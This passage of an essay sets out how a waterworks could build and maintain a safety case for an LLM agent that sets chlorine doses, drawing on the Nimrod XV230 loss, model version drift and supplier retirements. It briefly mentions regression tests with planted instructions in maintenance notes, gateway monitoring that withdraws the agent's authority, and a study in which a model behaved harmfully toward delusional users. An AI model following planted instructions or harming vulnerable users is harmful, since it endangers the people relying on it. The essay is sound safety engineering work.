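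Some changes are hard to recognise as challenges to the safety argument. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers will act on the buzzer, but a driver who hears it too often may learn to cancel it by reflex, and then the argument no longer holds even though the train hasn't changed.

*Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of methods for updating safety cases, found that companies still do this work by hand, which is costly and prone to error. It also found that the proposed methods mark more of a case than a change affects. Marking too much is better than marking too little, because an engineer can clear a wrongly marked claim fairly quickly, but nobody rechecks a claim that was wrongly left unmarked.

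### State what each side of the interface promises

The parts of an extended case have different authors, who may never meet. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes how a group of aerospace companies connected such parts using "contracts". Each contract matches a claim that one part needs with a claim that another part supports.

In their example, the programs on an aircraft computer must not interfere with one another, and the argument for the programs relies on the computer to keep them apart. The argument for the computer includes a claim that it does so, but further down it covers only two of the computer's partitions. Anyone who copied the claim without its context would wrongly apply it to all of them. The group first recorded its contracts in tables, but these had no room to explain why one claim supported another, so the group replaced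 each table with a short argument that includes a justification.

The waterworks needs contracts in both directions between the agent and the old controller. The safety argument for the agent relies on the controller to reject any setpoint outside its range. The controller's engineers might confirm that it does, except in maintenance mode. In return, the controller needs at least 40 minutes between setpoint changes. The contract can rely on the gateway to enforce that interval, but not on the agent's instructions.

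The model's supplier may promise very little. If the terms allow the supplier to replace the model without notice, the contract cannot support a claim about how a particular version behaves. The company then has to obtain a better promise or write an argument that does not depend on one.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew from 1969. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute, fire breached the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and began to descend. Their last radio call came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of another aircraft reported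 that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died. They could not have reached the fire, and the compartment where it started had no automatic fire suppression.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws that engineers introduced at three stages over 20 years:

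- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between the engines. It ran through a compartment beside the No. 7 fuel tank, and such pipes could reach 400 degrees.
- In about 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling pack that took its air from the duct. The duct therefore had to be hot whenever the pack was running, as a contributor to the aviation forum thread *Nimrod Airworthiness* points out.
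- In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. It replaced a rushed wartime version. During the Falklands War, the Ministry of Defence ordered refuelling equipment on April 13, 1982, for an aircraft that nobody had designed to use it, and the first test flight took place 17 days later, according to the RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War*.

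Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so the inquiry relied on photographs and recovered recordings. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he was less certain where the fuel came from. Most likely, it overflowed during refuelling and collected in the compartment. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling.

The duct was a hazard from the start because a nearby fuel pipe could leak onto it. Refuelling in flight gave fuel another way to reach the duct. The engineers who added the refuelling equipment could have found that danger only by asking where spilled fuel could go and what others had put there 20 years earlier.

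Between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence project team and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, prepared a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

BAE Systems listed the danger of fire from the duct as Hazard H73 but did not properly assess it. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", H73 among them, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

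Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the customer accepted the supposedly finished case during a slide presentation. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. In November 2004, while work on the case was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought this should have been a "wake up call".

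The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm a conclusion they had already reached. The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because about 20 of those years came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and the RAF began using the fleet much more heavily only in the late 1990s, when the aircraft were old.

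Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This conclusion is stronger than most judgements made in hindsight because the analysts had already recorded the hazard.

### When no safety case exists

The Nimrod's engineers were writing a safety case for an aircraft that had never had one, and many owners of old systems will be in the same position when they add AI. Haddon-Cave agrees with John McDermid and Tim Kelly that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the case the original designers should have written. People end up searching decades of design documents that describe the system as it was when new, without its wear, repairs and changed use.

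The recommended approach is to start from the operation as it is today, identify the hazards, their causes and the existing controls, and then decide which controls are inadequate. No system is absolutely safe, so the safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and show where work remains.

For the waterworks, this means the safety case covers the whole chlorine system, including the old controller, the pump and the staff. A case for the agent alone would assume that everything else was safe, the assumption that misled the Nimrod's engineers. The company needs to know whether the pump still delivers the dose it is set to, but not why someone chose that pump in 1994.

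Haddon-Cave also wants safety cases to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

### The BIG argument and closed models

Most safety cases for general-purpose AI so far cover only upstream safety, which concerns the model apart from any particular use. Habli and colleagues propose a structure that also covers the system around the model. They call it the BIG argument because it is balanced, integrated and grounded. It weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connects the social and technical reasoning, and starts from established safety practice. It has four parts:

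- An ethics argument explains how the company made trade-offs and why the people affected should accept them. At the waterworks, the savings go to the company while the people who drink the water bear most of the risk.
- A system argument covers the hazards and the controls around the AI. Most of the case for variant B belongs here, including the limiter, the trip and the operators.
- A purpose-specific model argument covers any model trained for one task, such as a network that estimates how dirty the river is from camera images. Variant B has none.
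- A general-purpose model argument covers what the model can do, the supplier's guardrails, and the results of evaluations and red teaming.

This structure makes clear that a supplier's safety report supports only one branch of the argument. The structure does not supply the evidence for that branch, however, and a company that builds on a closed model may have little.

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins and colleagues extend the BIG argument with upstream and downstream considerations for companies that integrate closed models. They warn that the way developers build such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed around one context of use. An integrator therefore needs to draw on research about the model as well as its own analysis of the host system.

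*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a good test flight is only part of the evidence. The waterworks company can document its own decisions from the day it chose the model, but not the supplier's earlier ones, so its safety argument should depend on the model as little as possible.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often claim an AI is no worse than what it replaces, although nobody ever formally certified the old arrangement. The waterworks might try to fill the gap this way, by claiming that the agent makes no more mistakes per change than an operator does. But at the same error rate, the agent's 50 changes a day would still produce 25 times as many wrong setpoints.

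### The case for variant B

The top claim might be that variant B is acceptably safe for setting the chlorine dose at this works, as long as the river is no dirtier than a set limit, the analyser is working and nobody is disinfecting pipes. Five claims could support it.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The company has found the serious hazards. | The assumption register, the control map and an inspection of the plant with its operators | The people who drew the map wanted the agent, and a connection they forgot is missing from every later step. |
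| The agent enters at most ten harmful setpoints a year. | 110 days of live trial without one, and a replay of three years of records | The trial contained few storms and no determined attacker. |
| The safeguards keep harmful releases to one in 10,000 years. | The layer-of-protection calculation, and tests of the limiter and the trip | After a storm, a dose within the usual range can be too low. |
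| Operators can take control in time. | Rehearsals with ordinary staff on every shift | The staff rehearsed while they still set doses by hand every day. |
| The agent cannot gain more authority without a new review. | The gateway's code and the account settings | An administrator can change the settings in minutes. |

Each objection needs an answer, a design change or a named person who accepts the remaining risk. Unanswered objections should stay visible on the first page. BAE Systems had marked hazards on the Nimrod "Open", but the people who signed the aircraft's safety case did not know how many were open.

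### Look for objections

An author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also warned that the large diagrams engineers use to display their arguments, some of them yards long, can give false comfort because of their complexity.

In response, Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to be "indefeasible", which means that people have looked for every credible objection and answered each one well enough that new information is unlikely to overturn the conclusion. They see the assurance case, their broader term for a safety case, as a way to challenge a decision as well as support it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents a related idea from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of an argument includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim might be false.

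The storm objection to variant B's safeguards is a good test of this approach. The controller's range check and the limiter would both accept 1.0 milligrams per litre, which may be dangerously low after heavy rain. Only the trip could then prevent a harmful release, and it fails one time in 100. If one of the agent's ten harmful setpoints a year gets past both checks in this way, the works would have 0.01 harmful releases a year, which is 100 times the target.

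The top claim excludes dirty river water, but something has to enforce the exclusion. A conventional switch could return control of the dose to the old controller when the river becomes too dirty, and the old controller's formula would raise the dose to match. If the switch fails one time in 100, the storm risk falls to 0.0001 a year, which is equal to the whole target. If operators also turn the agent off whenever forecasters expect heavy rain, and forget one time in ten, the storm risk falls to 0.00001. The other nine harmful setpoints contribute 9 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00009, so the total is exactly 0.0001.

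That meets the target with no margin, and only if the safeguards fail independently. The next objector should ask whether one blocked pipe could give both the switch and the trip a false reading.

Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge the criticism that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and say industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that Greenblatt is describing a bad one.

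The reply describes the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to meet that ideal too. A company can reduce the bias by asking a capable person with no stake in the project to argue against approval, and by giving that person time and full access to the evidence. If the objector finds no problems in a first draft, the company should suspect that the search was inadequate.

### Audits of the whole system

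Outside assessors will find few ready-made methods for judging an AI retrofit. Davis and colleagues searched for audits that examine how an AI system fits together with its other parts, its surroundings or other systems. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.

Few of the 58 documents cover systems like a waterworks. About 83% concerned purely algorithmic systems, and only 6.9% dealt with robots. General-purpose, generative and multimodal AI together accounted for 29.3%. The researchers searched in November 2024, so they missed the audits that followed the rapid spread of agents. Even so, a company should be wary of an assessor who claims to apply an established standard for this kind of audit.

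Davis and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where auditors come from outside, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur. An assessor can apply the last condition to variant B without waiting for a standard. The operator and the agent could overwrite each other's doses, and this fault would occur at the level of the whole system, so the assessor should test the operator, the agent and the old controller together rather than rely on separate test reports for each.

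### What the assessor needs to see

QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, but independence also requires that the assessor read the evidence, understand the system and be able to refuse approval without losing the fee. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. An assessor who checks only the process can miss substantive questions, such as whether the fuel could reach the duct.

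The company's own staff should still write the case, because they know the works. The assessor's job is to look for flaws in it, which requires access to three parties.

| Party | What the assessor needs | Refusals that should stop variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the host system | Visits to the plant, records of alarms and bypassed safeguards, and private conversations with operators on every shift | Refusing a test of the real limiter and trip, or refusing to let operators speak without a manager present |
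| Integrator | The agent's instructions, reference text and permissions, the gateway's code, and the results of every trial | Withholding failed or abandoned trials, or the list of unresolved hazards |
| Model supplier | The exact version, notice of changes, known limitations and failure modes, and a test service with the same filters as the live one | Refusing to identify the version or to give notice before changing it |

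If the waterworks company installs the agent itself, it has to provide everything in the first two rows.

It matters less if the supplier refuses to hand over the model's weights or training data, as most will. The assessor can approve variant B without them because the argument relies mainly on the limiter and the trip. If the company wanted to remove the limiter because it thought the model was reliable enough, the assessor would need far more from the supplier and should refuse approval without it.

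The supplier's refusal to identify the version or give notice is different, because the claim of at most ten harmful setpoints a year is based on trials of one version. A small waterworks has little power to make a large supplier agree to better terms. If the supplier still refuses, the company can switch to a model with downloadable weights and repeat the trials, or stay with variant A.

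## Keep the approval valid after the AI goes live

Suppose the supplier accepts the assessor's terms and the waterworks company switches on variant B. The assessor approved one configuration of model, instructions, tools and safeguards. The company may be unable to keep that configuration unchanged, because the supplier controls updates to the model, as Lee and colleagues point out.

Any of the following could change while the old controller, the pump and the pipes stay exactly as they were:

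- The model version. The supplier points the name that the company uses at a newer model.
- The supplier's filters and settings. A stricter filter starts refusing some requests that mention chlorine, which is a toxic gas.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every request. An engineer adds a line asking for shorter explanations.
- The connected tools. A software vendor changes the units in one field of the maintenance records.
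- The data. A new contractor writes service reports in a different style.
- The tasks. Operators start asking the agent about pipe pressure because it has been good at chlorine.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to distinguish supplier updates from local changes, because the two may need different monitoring. The waterworks can review its own changes, but it may never learn of some that the supplier makes.

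### Updates that changed behaviour

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worse although the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It then introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of responses. Anthropic had found no problem with that line in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

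The idle-session bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A similar bug could affect the waterworks agent every week, when it resumes after the day operators set the dose by hand. A test that runs its cases one after another would never include that pause.

A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, using simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and an AI grader, so the exact ratios are uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that both tests used a model name that the supplier can reassign to updated versions. Although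 the model's behaviour improved, the change would have made any safety evidence from August out of date.

Announced upgrades can also make a model worse at some tasks, even when its average score improves. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times on each of 900 benchmark tasks. On the instruction-following tasks, the average score rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was reliably worse on 8.3% of those tasks, with a success rate at least 20 points lower.

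The next upgrade lowered the strict score on the same tasks by 3.9 points. Almost all of that loss disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not have noticed those differences, but a gateway that accepts only a fixed format would reject the command, and the dose would not change.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

The obvious defence is to pin the version by requesting a dated model name instead of a general one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine model suppliers. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented versions that customers could pin. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept one general name in service for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

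Even when the model version is fixed, the supplier can still change its filters and the other software around the model. One researcher scored nine suppliers from public material and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one in its safety report. Suppliers could make this verifiable if they chose to, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms than the public material shows.

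Fixed versions also expire. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. In August 2025, the page offered at least six months' notice, with some exceptions. Anthropic now lists its newest models as available for at least a year after release. Cloud firms that resell the models may set different retirement dates.

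OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months for specialised ones, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Its list of coming shutdowns shows three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027.

Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is too short for variant B, because the claim of at most ten harmful setpoints a year rests on a 110-day live trial that restarts with each new model version. The company therefore has to start testing a successor before it receives a retirement notice. If it adopts a model on the day of release and the supplier retires it a year later, the trial leaves about 255 days of service. A model with downloadable weights avoids the deadline, but the company then has to run and secure the computers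 itself, or find a host that won't alter the model.

### Sudden loss of access

Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Claude without notice on April 17, 2026. Anthropic cited an unspecified breach of its usage policy, and Belo's employees lost the integrations and conversation histories they relied on for daily work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Belo regained access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. By then the case had drawn wide attention online, so a less visible customer might have waited longer.

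Two months later, a government order had the same effect on far more customers. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Global access to Fable 5 returned around the end of the month (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

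The two cases need different backups. In June, Anthropic's other models kept working, so an owner who had already tested one could have switched to it. That would not have helped Belo, which lost its whole account. A waterworks that wants to keep the agent running through both kinds of event needs a tested model from a second supplier. It is cheaper to make sure the works can run safely without an agent.

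### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles have had to deal with products whose software changes after approval.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Its guidance asks for three things:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the agency to assess
- a modification protocol, which sets out the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users
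- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

The maker can then make those modifications without a new submission if it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. For the bedside monitor that summarises the night's alarms, the plan might allow a newer version of the language model if its summaries mention every dangerous heart rhythm in a fixed set of recorded nights. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary test for whether it needs a new submission.

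The change plan works only if the maker decides when a change takes effect. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, patients are exposed to the new version before the maker has tested it. In October 2023 the FDA said it had authorised no device powered by a large language model. It has since cleared some image-analysis software built on broad medical-imaging models, but those are not general-purpose. In 2025 its public list of AI devices still did not identify which ones contained language models, so it is hard to tell whether the agency has since cleared a general-purpose model with a change plan.

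UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere. Whereas the FDA approves particular changes, Regulation 156 requires authorities to approve the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and to renew that approval at least every three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive it and check whether the update is compatible with their current configuration and whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the vehicle's approval.

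Under the regulation, software relevant to the approval also has an identification number that an inspector can read from the vehicle. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

This scheme doesn't work well for a car that uses a language model over the internet. The supplier can change the model's answers without sending anything to the car, so the number the inspector reads stays the same.

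### A change procedure for variant B

The waterworks can borrow from both regimes. It starts by recording the full configuration under one number: the exact model name, the system prompt and reference text, the tools and permissions, the gateway's code, the limits and the test results. The gateway should accept setpoints only when the supplier's response includes the approved model's name. This check catches a new version if the supplier reports it under a new name, but misses any change made under the same name.

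The company then decides in advance which changes trigger which tests.

| Change | Work required before the agent sets doses again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Regression set, replay of stored records, shadow running, then authority in stages |
| New filter or setting at the supplier | Regression set |
| Edited prompt or reference text | Regression set |
| New tool or permission | New hazard analysis, then the regression set |
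| New analyser, pump or water source | Review of the assumption register, then a replay with an updated simulator |
| New task | Classification as a new retrofit |

An unannounced change triggers nothing in this table, so the company should also run a small part of the regression set every night and treat any unexplained shift in the results as a change. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar mix for regulators, with some duties triggered by a known change to a component and others by a measured drift in behaviour.

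A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that the company reruns after each change. For variant B, it might contain 300 cases drawn from ordinary days, storms, sensor faults and maintenance notes with planted instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends a separate pass mark for each category of risk, so that better results on ordinary days cannot hide worse ones in storms. The paper's trial used only 25 prompts, and the authors acknowledge that nobody has a sound method for showing that such a set covers enough.

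*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of drift between two versions:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose a different type of outcome for the same case

At the waterworks, the types could be raising the dose, lowering it, leaving it alone and calling an operator. Suppose the versions differ on 27 of the 300 cases, so D is 9%. Some of that is chance, because the same model can make different choices when it is run twice on the same case. If two runs of the old version differ on 3% of cases, the update accounts for about six of the nine percentage points. Engineers should inspect all 27 cases, since the new choice may be better. They also have to compare the sizes of the dose changes, because D doesn't distinguish a rise of 0.1 milligrams per litre from a rise of 0.5.

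Each case needs many runs. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which running each case once missed 42% of the reliable changes. Running 300 cases 50 times each takes 15,000 requests, or about two hours if each request lasts ten seconds and 20 run at once.

The regression cases are few and deliberately difficult, so passing them doesn't restore the claim of ten harmful setpoints a year. Replaying three years of stored records supports that claim better and can be done within a 60-day notice period. The company should add the most recent months of records, because no engineer has tuned the agent to fit them. It should also keep the whole set on its own machines. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on November 30, 2026, and customers who stored their tests there had to move them.

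The company can find a successor faster by comparing candidates with the old model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, moved a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month to a new model when Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement. Verint first rejected two models that could not keep to the required output format, then compared the others with the old model on correctness, refusals, speed and style. It faces such a migration about every 12 months. For the waterworks, matching the old model is enough for the wording of work orders, but harmful setpoints need an absolute limit.

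### Count small changes together

Aircraft and railway rules both require companies to consider earlier changes along with the latest one. This approach also suits prompt changes and model updates, which are frequent and look minor. If the company accepts any change with a D of up to 4%, five accepted changes could together alter the agent's behavior in up to 20% of cases.

Adding up the changes from each upgrade can also overstate the total change. In Xu and Wu's instruction-following tests, results changed reliably on about 20% of tasks at each of the two upgrades, but differed on only 24% between the first model and the last, because some changes cancelled out. The company should therefore compare each new configuration with both its immediate predecessor and the last configuration that an assessor fully reviewed. It might require a new review when results differ from the reviewed configuration's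 on more than 10% of tasks.

Returning to an old model version is also a change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge search results and found that going back after a successful upgrade could break considerably more cases than the upgrade had. By then, staff may have adapted the prompt to the new version.

### Why removal gets harder

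On the first day of variant B, removing the agent is easy because the operators were setting the dose by hand the week before. Two years later, it may be harder. The company may have left the night shift to the agent and an on-call engineer, and new operators may have learned about chlorine mainly by approving the agent's proposals. The written procedure may begin with checking the agent's recommendation, and the old controller's formula may be out of date because the river has changed.

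Each of these decisions saves money or effort without changing the agent, but together they remove the fallback that the safety case relies on. If the agent becomes unavailable, the company needs an operator for seven extra night shifts a week, and it may no longer employ enough people who can do the work.

The company should review such decisions as it would the removal of any other safeguard. Before it cuts a shift, it should show in a drill that the remaining staff can run the works without the agent. The weekly manual day prepares them for an interruption like Belo's 15 hours, but it does not test a loss of more than two weeks, like the one in June 2026, which is long enough for holidays and sickness to matter. Running the works without the agent for a fortnight once a year would test this.

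### Monitoring and suspension

The safety case includes predictions of how often each safeguard will have to act, which the company can check once the AI is in service. Suppose the range check rejected two of every thousand setpoints during the trial. At 50 setpoints a day, the company should expect about two rejections every 20 days.

| Measure | Expected | Agent loses its authority when |
|---|---|---|
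| Rejections by the range check | 2 per 1,000 setpoints | there are 7 in a block of 1,000, or 3 in one day |
| Setpoints that reach the separate limiter and fail there | About 1 a year | there are 2 in a month |
| Activations of the trip caused by the agent | 1 in 100 years | there is 1 |
| Unapproved model name in a response | None | there is 1 |

If rejections were independent, a healthy agent would reach seven in a block by chance about once in 12 years. An agent whose rate had risen to ten per thousand would reach seven in 87% of blocks. Reaching seven rejections could take almost three weeks, so a daily threshold of three covers sudden failures. A healthy agent would reach three in a day about once in 18 years. If an update made one setpoint in ten fall outside the range, the agent would reach three on about 88% of days. Real rejections will cluster in difficult weather, so the company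 should expect more false alarms than calculated here.

The trip's threshold is strict because the safety case allows only 0.01 harmful setpoints a year to get past the other safeguards. Even one such setpoint in the first year would be strong evidence that the safety case is wrong, even if the trip worked and nobody drank unsafe water.

These counts don't include doses that are within range but wrong for the day, so the company should keep comparing setpoints with later chlorine readings, as it did during the trial. It should also track how often operators override the agent. A rise suggests that the agent's proposals have become worse, and a fall to zero may mean that operators have stopped checking them.

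Conventional software in the gateway should do the counting and withdraw the permission automatically. The system then reverts from variant B to variant A, in which the old controller sets the dose by its formula. After engineers have found the cause, someone outside the project should have to approve restoring the permission.

### Near misses and reporting duties

If the trip stops a bad dose from the agent, every other waterworks with a similar agent would benefit from hearing about it. Aviation has a system for sharing near misses. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which publishes the lessons without names. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person responsible reports them promptly.

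AI has no equivalent with the same reach. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) is its entry on Belo. But the monitor draws on news reports, so it would miss incidents that don't make the news, such as a dose that a valve stopped.

Legal duties mostly start with actual harm, though some cover events that could have caused it.

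| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices, 21 CFR 803 | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | Usually 30 days |
| EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 | Pilots, engineers and other listed staff, and their organisations | Events that may pose a significant risk to safety | 72 hours for each report |
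| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health | 15 days, or less for deaths and major disruption of infrastructure |
| EU cybersecurity, NIS2 directive | Larger water suppliers and other essential services | Significant incidents affecting computer systems | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
| US process plants, 29 CFR 1910.119 | Employer | Events that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | Internal investigation must begin within 48 hours |

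The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it follows the postponed dates for those systems. Even then, a bad dose that the trip stopped would not count as a serious incident, because it harmed nobody. Under NIS2 the company could report the near miss voluntarily, if it counts as a threat to the integrity of a computer system. The company could better reach other users of the same model by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to pass on such reports with customers' names removed, and by sending its own account to the water industry's associations.
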